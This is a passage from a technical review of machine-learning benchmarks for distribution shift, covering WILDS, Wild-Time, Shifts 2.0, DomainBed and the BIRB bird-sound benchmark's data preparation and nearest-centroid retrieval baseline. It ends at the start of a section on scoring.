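Camelyon17 consists of 455,954 patches, each 96 by 96 pixels, cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes at five hospitals. The task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. Koh and colleagues balanced the two classes in both the training and test sets, so the class mix does not change between them. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that most of the variation between hospitals comes from staining, the dyeing of tissue to make cells visible. Camelyon17 is therefore fairly close to a controlled benchmark, although its data are real.

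Accuracy fell from 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new hospital. Since guessing would score 50%, the network lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Although the dataset has nearly half a million patches, it has only one test hospital, and a different one might have given a much smaller or larger drop. Accuracy at the test hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

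FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, tests generalisation across time and region. The network has to identify the building or land use in each of 523,846 satellite images, choosing from 62 categories. Training images date from before 2013, validation images from 2013 to 2015, and test images from 2016 onwards. All five world regions appear in both training and test, but in unequal numbers, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. The score is accuracy in the region where the network does worst. Koh and colleagues give an example of a network that reached 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

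A network trained only on the older images averaged 32.3% accuracy in its worst region, while one trained on a mixture that included recent images reached 48.6%. Both were tested on the same images, so harder test images can't explain the gap.

FMoW also provides some of the best evidence for Hamer and colleagues' view that tests of one factor at a time can miss problems. The difference in accuracy between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. A developer who compared regions using only images from the training period would have missed it. In the Amazon review dataset, however, the differences between groups were similar whether or not the reviewers were new.

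PovertyMap is a regression task in which a model predicts the average wealth of an area from satellite images. It has 19,669 images from 23 countries, and the test countries are absent from training. A government might want such estimates for countries where household surveys are too expensive. Koh and colleagues calculate the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth separately for urban and rural areas, and report the lower of the two.

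| Dataset | What is new in the test | Score | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | Years, with a focus on the worst region | Worst-region accuracy (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Countries | Lower of two correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The gaps are in different units, so ranking the shifts by them makes little sense. For PovertyMap, the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Squared, these figures mean that the predictions account for 36% of the variation in wealth in familiar countries and only 20% in new ones.

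### Wild-Time: gradual change

FMoW splits its data into past and future only once. But in many applications, conditions drift a little every year and developers retrain as they go. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) brings together five datasets that change mainly over time: American school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines, and titles of research preprints.

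Models are tested in two ways. The first uses a fixed split, as in FMoW. For the yearbook portraits, where the task is to predict the student's recorded gender, a model trains on photographs from before 1970 and is tested on photographs from later decades, when hairstyles differ. The second imitates regular retraining, in which a developer updates the model at each time step and scores it on the next few steps. Both tests report the average score and the score in the worst period, because a model with a good average may still fail badly in one period.

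In the task of assigning preprint titles to research categories, the most likely category for the same words can change over time. Titles about attacks on neural networks used to belong mostly to computer security, and later became more common in machine learning. This is a change in p(y|x), which a change of camera usually doesn't cause, and recognising familiar inputs more reliably would not help with it.

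Across the benchmark, performance dropped by an average of 20% from familiar to later data, and none of the 13 methods tested closed the gap. Some of these methods need the training data in labelled groups, which a continuous stream doesn't have. Yao and colleagues made groups by sliding a window along the timeline, so that years one to three form one group and years two to four form the next. The adapted methods still did not substantially improve on ERM.

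### Shifts 2.0: scoring uncertainty as well as accuracy

A model that is unreliable under some shifts can still be useful if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, so that a person can take over. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) scores models jointly on their reliability under shift and on how well their confidence signals likely errors. It adds two tasks to an earlier collection: marking multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans, and estimating the power consumption of cargo ships.

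The score comes from an error-retention curve. A program ranks the model's predictions from least to most certain, replaces them with the correct answers in that order, and records how much error remains after each replacement. A smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. If those 10 are also its least certain answers, the error reaches zero after 10 replacements and the area is 0.005. If its certainty is unrelated to its mistakes, the error falls gradually over all 100 replacements and the area is 0.05.

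Because the area combines two qualities in one number, a model can score better while making more mistakes. A model with 20 wrong answers, all ranked as least certain, has an area of 0.02, which is better than that of the model that makes half as many mistakes but gives no useful warning. That ranking suits a hospital where a radiologist checks doubtful scans, but not a system that nobody supervises, so it helps that Malinin and colleagues also report accuracy separately.

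Their scans also show how little data some real applications offer. The training set has 33 scans from centres in France and the Netherlands, and the final shifted test has 74 private scans from Lausanne. Scores for marking the lesions fell by more than 10% at unfamiliar centres. A newer, transformer-based network scored about 2% higher than an older one throughout, but its score fell by about as much under the shift. The centres differ in scanners and image resolution, and also in their experts' guidelines for marking lesions, so part of the drop may be disagreement between experts about where a lesion ends.

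Malinin and colleagues criticise WILDS for assuming that developers know which group each example belongs to. In their own benchmark, a model gets no information about whether or how the data have shifted. The assumption matters most for the specialised training algorithms, most of which can't run without group labels.

### What the specialised algorithms try to do

Three of these algorithms appear in nearly every comparison, and each changes the quantity that training minimises.

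Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average error with the error of the worst group. For two groups of equal size with losses L₁ and L₂, Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, write the contrast as follows:

ERM: (L₁ + L₂)/2  Group DRO: max(L₁, L₂)

The difference between ERM and Group DRO is clearer when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose camera A supplies 900 photographs and camera B supplies 100. A model that errs on 5% of A's photographs and 40% of B's has an average error of 8.5%. Another that errs on 10% and 20% has an average error of 11%. The first model is better under ERM, which minimises average error, and the second is better under Group DRO, which minimises the error on the worst group.

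Feature alignment trains a network so that its internal features are similar across the training groups, in the hope that they will also be similar in a new group. CORAL, the version used in most comparisons, adds a penalty when the averages and covariances of the features differ between groups. If staining makes one hospital's features systematically higher than another's, the penalty pushes the network towards features that staining doesn't affect. Alignment can go wrong when the groups contain different mixes of classes, because their average features should then differ, as with realignment in the earlier two-class example.

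Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features on which the same simple classifier is best in every group. Suppose dark stain goes with tumours at one hospital and with healthy tissue at another. The best use of stain colour then differs between the hospitals, so IRM penalises a network that relies on it. If enlarged cell nuclei indicate tumours at both hospitals, the best use of that feature is the same at both, and IRM doesn't penalise a network for relying on it.

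All three rely on an assumption about how the new group will resemble the old ones. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the assumption fails even though the network has learned something true. A network may learn that webbed feet identify ducks in every training group, and learn no other feature. It then fails to recognise a swimming duck, whose feet are under water. Kim and colleagues use the example to argue for their own algorithm, which learns several such features, so they have an interest in this explanation. It is still a plausible reason why removing false clues is not enough.

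### DomainBed: the same conditions for every algorithm

By 2020, papers proposing such algorithms had reported steady gains for years, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reran fourteen algorithms, including ERM, under the same conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The groups in the other five include photographs and sketches, photographs from separate collections, and images from camera traps at different sites (Terra Incognita).

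For each dataset, they held out one group for testing and trained on the rest, repeating this for every group. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and held-out group. They ran the entire study three times from scratch to see how much of any difference was due to luck, training 58,000 models in total.

Their main methodological point concerns how to pick one of the 20 settings. Nobody has data from the new conditions, so the choice needs an assumption about what those conditions will be like. They argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they compare three rules:

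- Choose the setting that scores best on held-out data from the training groups, which assumes that the new group will be similar to them.
- Leave out each training group in turn, score the model on it, and choose the setting with the best average. The assumption here is that the new group will differ from the training groups about as much as they differ from each other.
- Choose the setting that scores best on data from the test group itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a fair test, but it gives an idea of what better choices could achieve.

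Averaged over all seven datasets, the accuracies (in %) came out as follows:

| | Held-out data from training groups | Leave one group out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point, and that none of the improvements is statistically significant. Their averages support the one-point limit under two of the three rules. Under the leave-one-out rule, CORAL is 1.8 points ahead, though much of its lead comes from the coloured digits and Terra Incognita, where results varied a good deal between repetitions. In a first version of the study, with nine algorithms (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), CORAL led ERM by only 0.2 points under the first rule, compared with 0.9 in the published version. The large gains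 reported in earlier papers disappeared when the algorithms were tested under the same conditions, but CORAL may well be slightly better than ERM on these datasets, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend it alongside ERM.

One paper reported 87.8% accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using an algorithm called RSC. In DomainBed, RSC scored 85.2% and ordinary training (ERM) scored 85.5%.

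Some of ERM's strength comes from ordinary good practice. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any algorithm gained over ERM. The average understates the effect because it includes the two datasets of digits, which use a different network. On the other five, the gain is about 5 points. The scores are also close together because many of the algorithms become ERM when their extra penalty is zero, and a sensible search will set the penalty low unless it helps on the validation data.

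The choice of settings often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 46.1% under the first rule and 53.0% with the oracle, while the best specialised algorithm scored 48.6% under the first rule. The effect was larger for IRM on the coloured digits, where it scored 52.0% under the first rule and 67.7% with the oracle, against 51.5% and 57.8% for ERM. Some of IRM's 20 settings reduced the network's reliance on colour. But colour still predicts the label in the training groups, so settings that used it scored better on held-out data from those groups.

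Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that their negative result comes from one set of networks and datasets, and that better versions of the same algorithms could still overtake ERM. They also doubt that most of the datasets are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few for training. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, so they had already been trained on photographs even when those in PACS were left out of the final round of training. ERM scored 97.2% on PACS when photographs were the held-out group, compared with 79.3% for sketches.

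### The same comparison on WILDS

WILDS partly addresses the complaint about realism, and its datasets usually have many more groups to learn from. Koh and colleagues trained all three specialised algorithms on most of the datasets and used the validation groups to choose settings. The scores below are all for the shifted test and use the same units as before.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
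|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

On the first four datasets, only CORAL beat ERM, and only on iWildCam. Its gain of 1.8 points closed about a ninth of the gap to the familiar score. IRM halved the iWildCam score. The differences on Camelyon17 are hard to interpret because repeated runs of the same algorithm varied by 6 to 8 points.

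CivilComments is the exception. It contains 448,000 online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones. Models tend to treat any mention of certain groups, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity. With ERM, the familiar score (average accuracy) is 92.2% and the shifted score (accuracy on the worst-served group) is 56.0%. Group DRO raised the shifted score to 70.0%. It was designed for cases like this, where the groups in the test also appear in training, but in small numbers. CORAL and IRM did well too, but Koh and colleagues credit those gains to the fact that their versions of both methods also sampled the rare groups more often. Giving more weight to a neglected group requires examples of it, so this approach doesn't help with a hospital that has supplied no slides.

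Koh and colleagues hoped that algorithms designed for such data would do better, since CORAL and Group DRO were invented for other problems. Later comparisons have still shown little advantage over ERM. Yao and colleagues found no substantial gains on data that change over time. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, already treated ERM's success as established and looked for a theory to explain it. Jeon and colleagues, in the 2025 comparison of 26 methods described earlier, found no clear advantage for specialised methods either.

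The absolute scores are more dated than the comparison. They come from networks of about 2020, mostly ResNets and DenseNets, and are a poor guide to how a current model would do on iWildCam or FMoW. If a network learned from web images collected in 2024, its training data may also include satellite pictures from 2016 and later, in which case FMoW no longer tests it on years it has not seen. Even so, scale had not made such tasks easy by 2024, judging by GPT-4o's scores on wildlife and satellite images in the tests by Jeon and colleagues.

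### Familiar accuracy as a guide to shifted accuracy

If specialised training helps so little, developers might do best to build the model that is most accurate on familiar data and expect it to be the best elsewhere too. Taori and colleagues found a near-perfect relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2, which supports this approach. The gain from a larger network in DomainBed also supports it, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a pretrained model's accuracy on ImageNet is the main influence on how well it generalises to new groups.

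The strategy can fail when a false clue works throughout the training data, as colour does in the coloured digits. Real data could contain similar clues, such as the waterhole that predicts zebras, but it's hard to know in advance how strong they are.

Results on DomainBed and WILDS differ on which validation data works better. In DomainBed, choosing settings on familiar groups gave better results on shifted data than choosing them on held-out groups. On WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that validation on unfamiliar groups did as well or better. They suggest that the number of groups may explain the difference, which seems likely. PACS, in DomainBed, has only four styles. With one held out for testing and another for validation, a network trains on just two, and a setting that suits sketches may be wrong for cartoons. iWildCam, in WILDS, has hundreds of cameras, so the validation cameras are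 a reasonable sample of what a new camera might be like.

Researchers call a close relation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data "accuracy on the line", after Miller and colleagues (2021). More recently, Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, examined it in 44 chest X-ray models, from small ResNets to large general-purpose networks, with 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health as the familiar data. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with a disease ranks above a random one without it. After a standard transformation that straightens the relation, performance on the familiar data had a correlation of between 0.785 and 0.832 with performance on three outside collections, one of them Vietnamese, so it accounted for roughly two-thirds of the differences between models on those collections.

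On a fourth collection, the correlation was only 0.450, so the score on familiar data accounted for about a fifth of the differences between models. That collection tests only for pneumonia, while the score on familiar data is an average over 14 findings. A model can be good at detecting most diseases and mediocre at pneumonia, so the weak correlation may reflect the mismatch between tasks more than the change of hospital. Developers who rely on accuracy on familiar data should at least measure it on the task the model will perform.

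Even the high correlations are less useful for choosing between two good models. The 44 models differ widely in design and training, and a wide range of quality tends to raise a correlation. The ranking of the best few could still change at a new hospital.

Mahbub and Biswas try to predict the remaining differences without any data from the new hospital. Their score, STAMP, compares how much a model's outputs change between two X-rays of the same patient with how much they change between X-rays of different patients:

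STAMP = 1 − (average squared change, same patient) / (average squared change, different patients)

If the two averages are 0.05 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. A high score means that the outputs depend mostly on the patient and little on how the picture was taken. On the three larger comparisons, STAMP predicted performance on outside data about as well as ROC-AUC on familiar data did. It also helped identify which models would do better or worse on outside data than expected from their performance on familiar data, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51. For ImageNet models, a version of STAMP that compares images of the same class remained a good predictor of performance on shifted data after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for standard accuracy.

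This suggests that familiar data contain useful information about robustness that accuracy alone doesn't measure. But the study is a recent preprint by the inventors of the score, and STAMP performed only slightly better than simpler alternatives. Its average rank correlation with outside performance was 0.715, versus 0.709 for a variant that compares an X-ray with a rotated copy of itself.

The theory behind STAMP also assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. This is often approximately true for new scanners and new patients. It is false for the preprint titles in Wild-Time, because the correct category for the same words changed after the training period, and no measurement on the older titles could have revealed that change.

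## Turning field and citizen-science recordings into a benchmark

In WILDS, the training and test photographs of wildlife come from the same kind of camera, set up in different places. BIRB's training and test recordings have less in common, since the training data are volunteers' focal recordings and the main test data are ecologists' soundscapes. Hamer and colleagues had to turn both into short labelled clips, and some of their choices in doing so affect what the benchmark measures.

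### Why birds suit the purpose

Most of the more than 10,000 bird species are highly vocal. Birds live in almost every habitat, with very different background sounds, and people have recorded them for decades. Hamer and colleagues think birds are probably the most recorded group of animals in the world. Datasets of other animals' sounds tend to be much smaller.

Bird sound is also hard to classify. A brown thrasher, a North American songbird, can sing more than 1,000 types of song, including imitations of other species. Some species have local dialects, so a model trained on birds from one valley may not recognise the same species in the next. At dawn many birds sing at once, so their songs overlap in recordings.

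Conservationists want models that can do this. They use sound recordings to look for endangered animals, detect invasive species early and check whether a policy has helped. Recorders are cheap to leave running, so a project can collect thousands or even millions of hours of audio, far more than anyone could listen to.

### Recordings of one bird and recordings of a place

BIRB's training data come from Xeno-Canto, a website where people have shared wildlife recordings since 2005. Its thousands of contributors include both amateurs and professionals (Vellinga, 2024, *Soundscapes from around the world*). When Hamer and colleagues copied the archive in July 2022, it held more than 750,000 recordings of over 10,000 bird species. It has since passed a million recordings and now also covers frogs, bats and grasshoppers.

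Nearly all of these are focal recordings, each labelled with one focal species. This is a weak label because it doesn't mark when the species sings. Files last from a few seconds to more than an hour, often with long gaps between songs. Contributors can also list species heard in the background, but many lists are incomplete or missing. Other users can discuss and correct an identification, so the focal label is usually right. In 2024, the Dutch museum and research centre Naturalis announced an algorithm that suggests names for unidentified recordings from Europe (*A birdsong AI joins the world's biggest bird sound forum*). A model may therefore have influenced some labels in newer copies of the archive, but BIRB's copy predates the algorithm.

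Soundscape recordings have much more detailed labels. An expert works from a spectrogram, a picture of sound in which time runs left to right, frequency runs bottom to top, and brightness shows intensity. The expert draws a box around each call to mark its time and pitch, then names the species. This takes a long time. For *An annotated set of audio recordings of Eastern North American birds* (2021), a team at a Pennsylvania nature reserve drew 16,052 boxes for 385 minutes of dawn chorus, or about 42 a minute. The team presented the dataset as the first free collection of bird soundscapes labelled by time, frequency and species.

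A model that moves from Xeno-Canto to a soundscape meets all of these changes together:

| | Focal recording | Soundscape recording |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Often a directional microphone, aimed by hand | A fixed microphone that picks up sound from every direction |
| Distance | The recordist can move closer | The bird may be anywhere in earshot |
| Noise | The target bird usually stands out | Wind, rain or insects may be nearly as loud as the bird |
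| Birds per clip | One main bird, sometimes with others behind it | Often several at once, especially at dawn |
| Species mix | Thousands of species, depending on what people choose to upload | 19 to 132 species in each of BIRB's regions, depending on which ones call there |
| Labels | One main species per file, mostly from volunteers | Experts' boxes around the calls they could identify |

Even the change of equipment would be hard to correct for by calculation. Several of the soundscape sets, including those from New York and Peru, come from SWIFT recorders. According to the descriptions of these sets, the microphones are assumed to respond about equally to frequencies between 100 Hz and 7.5 kHz, but nobody measured this. In Storkey's notation for domain shift, x = f(x₀), the function f is only roughly known for the soundscapes, and for Xeno-Canto it varies between contributors.

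The recordings with worse sound quality have better labels. Hamer and colleagues consider the soundscape labels the most reliable, followed by Xeno-Canto's focal labels and then its lists of background species. The soundscape labels still have gaps because the annotators generally ignored calls that were too faint. In *Peruvian Bird Audio Dataset Questions* (2023), a thread on a conservation technology forum, developers reported what looked like an unlabelled species in the Peru recordings. If a model correctly identifies an unlabelled bird, the benchmark counts the answer as a mistake.

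### From audio files to labelled clips

Xeno-Canto followed the IOC World Bird List, while the soundscape annotators followed the eBird taxonomy used by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. The two lists mostly agree, but both change regularly as ornithologists rename, split and merge species. If one list has a single species where the other has two, a model can recognise a bird correctly and still be marked wrong. Hamer and colleagues converted all the labels to the 2021 eBird taxonomy with a partly automated procedure, but gave up on four species, including the red-eyed vireo and the green jay.

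BIRB also leaves out recordings that Xeno-Canto withholds from the public because the species are at risk from poaching or harassment, so it can't be used to test models on some of the birds that conservationists most need to find.

The next problem was to find the birdsong within Xeno-Canto's files. A ten-minute file may contain only a minute of song, and the label gives no times. Hamer and colleagues used a peak-finding program that first turns the sound into a spectrogram. The program cuts the sound into overlapping pieces, measures the energy in each piece at each frequency, and places the results side by side as columns. The pieces are 80 milliseconds long and start every 10 milliseconds, so six seconds of sound become about 600 columns. The frequency bands follow the mel scale, which roughly matches how people hear pitch and uses narrower bands at low frequencies than at high ones.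 The program then takes the logarithm of each value so that quiet sounds still show up beside loud ones.

To remove steady background noise, the program goes through the frequency bands one at a time:

1. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the band's values over the whole recording.
2. It sets aside every value more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, since these values are probably not background.
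3. It recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the remaining values. These describe the background.
4. It returns to all the values, keeps those more than 0.75 standard deviations above the background mean, and subtracts that mean from them.

An invented example shows why the program calculates the mean twice. Suppose the background in one band has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a loud bird raises the level to 3.0 for a tenth of the recording. This raises the overall mean to 1.2 and the standard deviation to about 0.63. If the program applied step 4 to these figures, it would discard everything below about 1.67, including a fainter bird at 1.5. Once it excludes the loud song and recalculates, the threshold drops to 1.15 and it keeps both birds. The program mostly removes the sound of a stream or a constant insect hum, because steady noise raises the background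 mean in its own bands. A dog's bark is brief, so the program keeps it along with the birds.

The program then adds up the remaining energy across all frequencies at each moment and looks for peaks between half a second and two seconds wide. It drops weak peaks and keeps a six-second slice for each of the five strongest. If it finds no peak, it takes the first six seconds of the file. The limit of five prevents a few very long recordings from dominating the training data, so species proportions stay close to those in the archive. Training uses a random five-second piece of each slice.

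Each slice inherits the label of its file. But the program only detects bursts of sound and cannot check whether they come from the labelled species, or from a bird at all. If the focal species sings softly while another bird calls loudly beside the microphone, some slices will have the wrong label.

The soundscapes don't need peak-finding, because the experts' boxes already give the times. The program cuts each recording into five-second windows that start every 2.5 seconds, and uses the boxes to label them. An hour of audio yields 1,439 windows. Because the windows overlap, any call shorter than 2.5 seconds fits whole into at least one of them. But a single call can appear in two or three windows, and a model that misses it in one will probably miss it in the next. A million of these windows therefore provide much less evidence than a million independent ones would.

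The way Hamer and colleagues selected clips probably adds to the covariate shift in BIRB, beyond the differences in microphone and place. The training slices are the loudest moments of recordings in which someone was already pointing a microphone at a bird. The test windows are cut from soundscapes at fixed intervals, so they include faint and incomplete calls.

### The regions, and the competition behind them

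BIRB has seven soundscape sets. The figures below are the ones that Hamer and colleagues give.

| Region | Use in BIRB | Hours | Species | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Choosing a model's settings | 6 | 48 | 16,052 |
| New York State | Test, species made rare in training | 285 | 96 | 50,760 |
| Island of Hawai'i | Test, species withheld from training | 51 | 27 | 59,583 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | Test, species withheld from training | 34 | 89 | 6,952 |
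| Sierra Nevada | Test, mixed | 33 | 56 | 20,147 |
| High Sierra Nevada | Test, additional | 34 | 19 | 10,296 |
| Peru | Test, mixed | 21 | 132 | 14,798 |

Two rows don't match the descriptions that accompany the original data. *A collection of fully-annotated soundscape recordings from the Northeastern United States* (2022), the source of the New York set, lists 81 species, compared with 96 in BIRB. *A collection of fully-annotated soundscape recordings from the southern Sierra Nevada* (2023) has 100 ten-minute recordings, or about 17 hours, which is half of BIRB's figure. It also lists 21 species, compared with 19 in BIRB. The label counts match in both cases.

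All of these sets except Pennsylvania come from BirdCLEF, a recurring competition in recognising birds by sound. Its organisers supply training recordings from Xeno-Canto and test entries on soundscapes, so competitors had faced the same change of recording conditions for years before BIRB. The overview of the 2018 competition already contrasted single-species recordings with soundscapes in its title. The competition used recordings from New York in 2019 to 2021, Peru in 2020, the coffee farms and the Sierra Nevada in 2021, and Hawai'i in 2022. It has since expanded to other animals, and the 2026 edition uses recordings from the Pantanal wetlands of Brazil, according to ImageCLEF.

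BIRB adds a common list of species to these sets and controls which species a model can learn from before the test. The recordings have been public since 2022 or early 2023, so a newer model may have trained on them.

The ecologists behind each set recorded for their own reasons and did not all sample the same way. In New York, they picked hour-long files at random from 30 recorders in one bird sanctuary, covering every hour of one day a week from February to August. *A collection of fully-annotated soundscape recordings from the Southwestern Amazon Basin* (2022), the Peru set, contains 21 hours of audio, all recorded between five and six in the morning, when many tropical species do almost all their singing. The recorders stood at least 450 metres from the river to reduce noise. For *A collection of fully-annotated soundscape recordings from the Western United States* (2022), the Sierra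 Nevada team preferred ridges to gullies because sound carries better from ridges.

The Hawaiian set is the most selective. According to *A collection of fully-annotated soundscape recordings from the Island of Hawai'i* (2022), the researchers first searched their recordings for the species each project was studying and dropped any recording without them. Six of the 27 species are threatened or endangered. An ecologist searching unselected audio from the same forests would probably find these six less often than they appear in this set.

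These choices change p(y), the frequency of each species. The label shift between Xeno-Canto and a soundscape set therefore reflects how people sampled the recordings as well as which birds live in the area.

The annotators' rules differ too, so the number of labels is a poor guide to how much birds call at a site. The Hawai'i recordings have nearly 1,200 boxes per hour, and those from coffee farms in Colombia and Costa Rica have about 200. But in *A collection of fully-annotated soundscape recordings from neotropical coffee farms* (2023), annotators could put several calls into one box if the pauses between them were shorter than five seconds, while in Hawai'i the limit was half a second. If a bird gives a short call every two seconds for a minute, the coffee-farm rule allows a single box and the Hawai'i rule requires 30. Cutting the audio into windows removes much of this difference, because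 each window is labelled only for whether the species is present. It also creates a small problem, because a five-second window inside a long box may contain almost nothing but a pause.

### Rare, withheld and mixed species

Hamer and colleagues removed some of the training data to test how models cope with species that have few or no labelled recordings. The unmodified data would have tested only the change from Xeno-Canto to soundscapes, with whatever imbalance the archive already had.

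For each New York species, which they call "artificially rare", they kept ten randomly chosen focal recordings for training, which give at most 50 slices, and reserved other focal recordings for testing. This tests how well a model learns a class that makes up a tiny part of its training data, when other species may have hundreds of recordings. Truly rare birds would be more realistic but would leave few recordings to test on.

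The benchmark's training data excludes every Xeno-Canto recording that names a species from the Hawaiian set or the set from Colombia and Costa Rica, whether as the focal bird or in the background list. A model can therefore find these birds only by comparing embeddings with those of a few labelled examples supplied at test time.

Hamer and colleagues describe the Peru and Sierra Nevada sets as mixing available and withheld species, although one of their figure captions puts all the Sierra Nevada species in the training data. When they withheld a species, they excluded its recordings from every location. The only species they withheld were those in the Hawaiian set and the Colombian and Costa Rican set, so a withheld bird in Peru must also occur in one of those two sets. The mixed condition is closest to ordinary fieldwork, where a model has learned some of the local birds well and others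 badly or not at all.

Species are withheld only from the training labels. Because lists of background species are often incomplete, a withheld Hawaiian honeycreeper could still be singing behind another bird in a training file. This could make the test easier or harder. The network might learn something useful about the honeycreeper's song, but because it is trained to name the other bird whatever is in the background, it might equally learn to ignore the honeycreeper.

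BIRB sets aside the Pennsylvania recordings for choosing settings such as the learning rate, much as WILDS uses its validation cameras. Models train only on focal recordings, but labelled soundscapes still influence which version is tested. The Pennsylvania sample is narrow, since all six hours come from one reserve and were recorded at dawn in spring or summer. Settings that work well on it may be wrong for afternoon recordings from a coffee farm.

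### What the designers still had to choose

Some of BIRB's design choices are of the kind that Hamer and colleagues criticise in artificial benchmarks. It limits New York's birds to ten recordings each and excludes the Hawaiian recordings on Xeno-Canto, although nobody in the field sets such a limit and an ecologist in Hawai'i would naturally use those recordings. Both conditions are controlled tests of scarce labels, but the noise, distance and overlapping song in the data are natural.

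Artificial rarity may also be easier for a model to handle than real rarity. Ten recordings drawn at random from a species with many recordings probably come from several places and people. For a species that is hard to find, all ten might come from one person with one microphone on one mountainside, and a model could then learn features of the microphone or the site along with the song.

The withheld species are a better match for other uses. Hamer and colleagues suggest that an ecologist might search for a particular type of call, for example to compare the numbers of young and adult birds. Xeno-Canto's species labels don't distinguish types of call, so the search would have to start from a few examples, even for a common bird.

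The choice of regions also limits the conclusions. Five of the seven soundscape sets come from the United States and the other two from Latin America. The six test sets cover at most 419 species (fewer if some occur in more than one set), while the training archive has over 10,000. A model could score well on BIRB but perform badly in Africa, Asia, Europe or Australia.

Hamer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of fixed-length clips rules out some methods that use longer stretches of sound. A model that scores each five-second window separately can't use the next call to help identify an uncertain one, as a human listener can. Their baseline system also ignores location, elevation and time of year, although BIRB lets developers add such information. An ecologist would normally use this information to rule out species that don't live in the area, so the baseline may have a harder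 task than a model in the field.

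## Retrieving bird calls from a few examples: the simple baseline and its results

BIRB's task resembles an ecologist's search for one bird species. The ecologist has a few clips of the bird and many hours of forest audio, and wants a list of windows to listen to, most promising first. Hamer and colleagues therefore score a model on how well it ranks the windows. The model doesn't have to name the bird in each window or decide how far down the list the ecologist should listen.

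### One search, step by step

A query consists of a species code and k labelled clips of that species, the exemplars, where k is 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The baseline system then works as follows:

1. Draw k exemplars at random from the species' six-second Xeno-Canto slices, and keep the middle five seconds of each.
2. Run each exemplar through a trained network and store its embedding. The network is frozen, which means that its internal numbers no longer change.
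3. Average the k embeddings.
4. Embed every candidate window with the same network.
5. Sort the candidates by how similar their embeddings are to the average.
6. Score the ranking against the labels.
7. Repeat with new random exemplars, for five sets in all, and average the five scores.

The average q and the similarity s(x) of a candidate x are

q = (1/k) Σ f(xᵢ)

s(x) = q · f(x) / (‖q‖ ‖f(x)‖)

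Here f(x) is the embedding of x, and the dot product q · f(x) multiplies the matching entries of q and f(x) and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths ‖q‖ and ‖f(x)‖ gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the two exemplars were (3, 1) and (1, 3), so that their average, q, was (2, 2). A candidate at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.99 and one at (0, 5) a similarity of 0.71, so the first would rank higher. Only direction matters, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) would both score 1.

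Researchers call the average a centroid or a prototype, and they call the method nearest-centroid search. *Birds, bats and beyond* (2024), a review from Google DeepMind, describes it as a simple but strong baseline for few-shot learning. Some networks, such as the prototypical networks in *Learning to detect an animal sound from five examples* (2023), are trained specifically for this kind of comparison. Their training consists of many small problems, each with a few examples per class, so that clips of the same class end up close to their average. BIRB's bird networks learn by ordinary classification, and the baseline applies the averaging afterwards.

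Hamer and colleagues chose this method partly for speed. A program can embed a large archive once and then search it for any species with one similarity calculation per window. If the network changed with every query, the program would have to embed the archive again. The method also lets researchers test any embedding model without writing a few-shot learning algorithm.

The exemplars are always focal recordings, but their source depends on the species. For New York's artificially rare birds, they come from the ten recordings in the training data, so a set of 16 must include more than one slice from at least one recording. For withheld species, they come from Xeno-Canto recordings that the network never trained on. When searching soundscapes, the baseline has to match a bird recorded close to the microphone with the same species recorded farther away. Recording conditions therefore differ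 between the query and the candidates, as well as between the training and test data.

For New York, Hawai'i, and Colombia and Costa Rica, BIRB also has a set of focal candidates from Xeno-Canto for comparison. The program cuts these recordings into overlapping five-second windows and gives every window the label of its file, even if the bird is silent. A good model will rank many of the silent windows low and be penalised for it, so the focal scores are probably lower than they would be with exact labels.

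### Scoring a ranking

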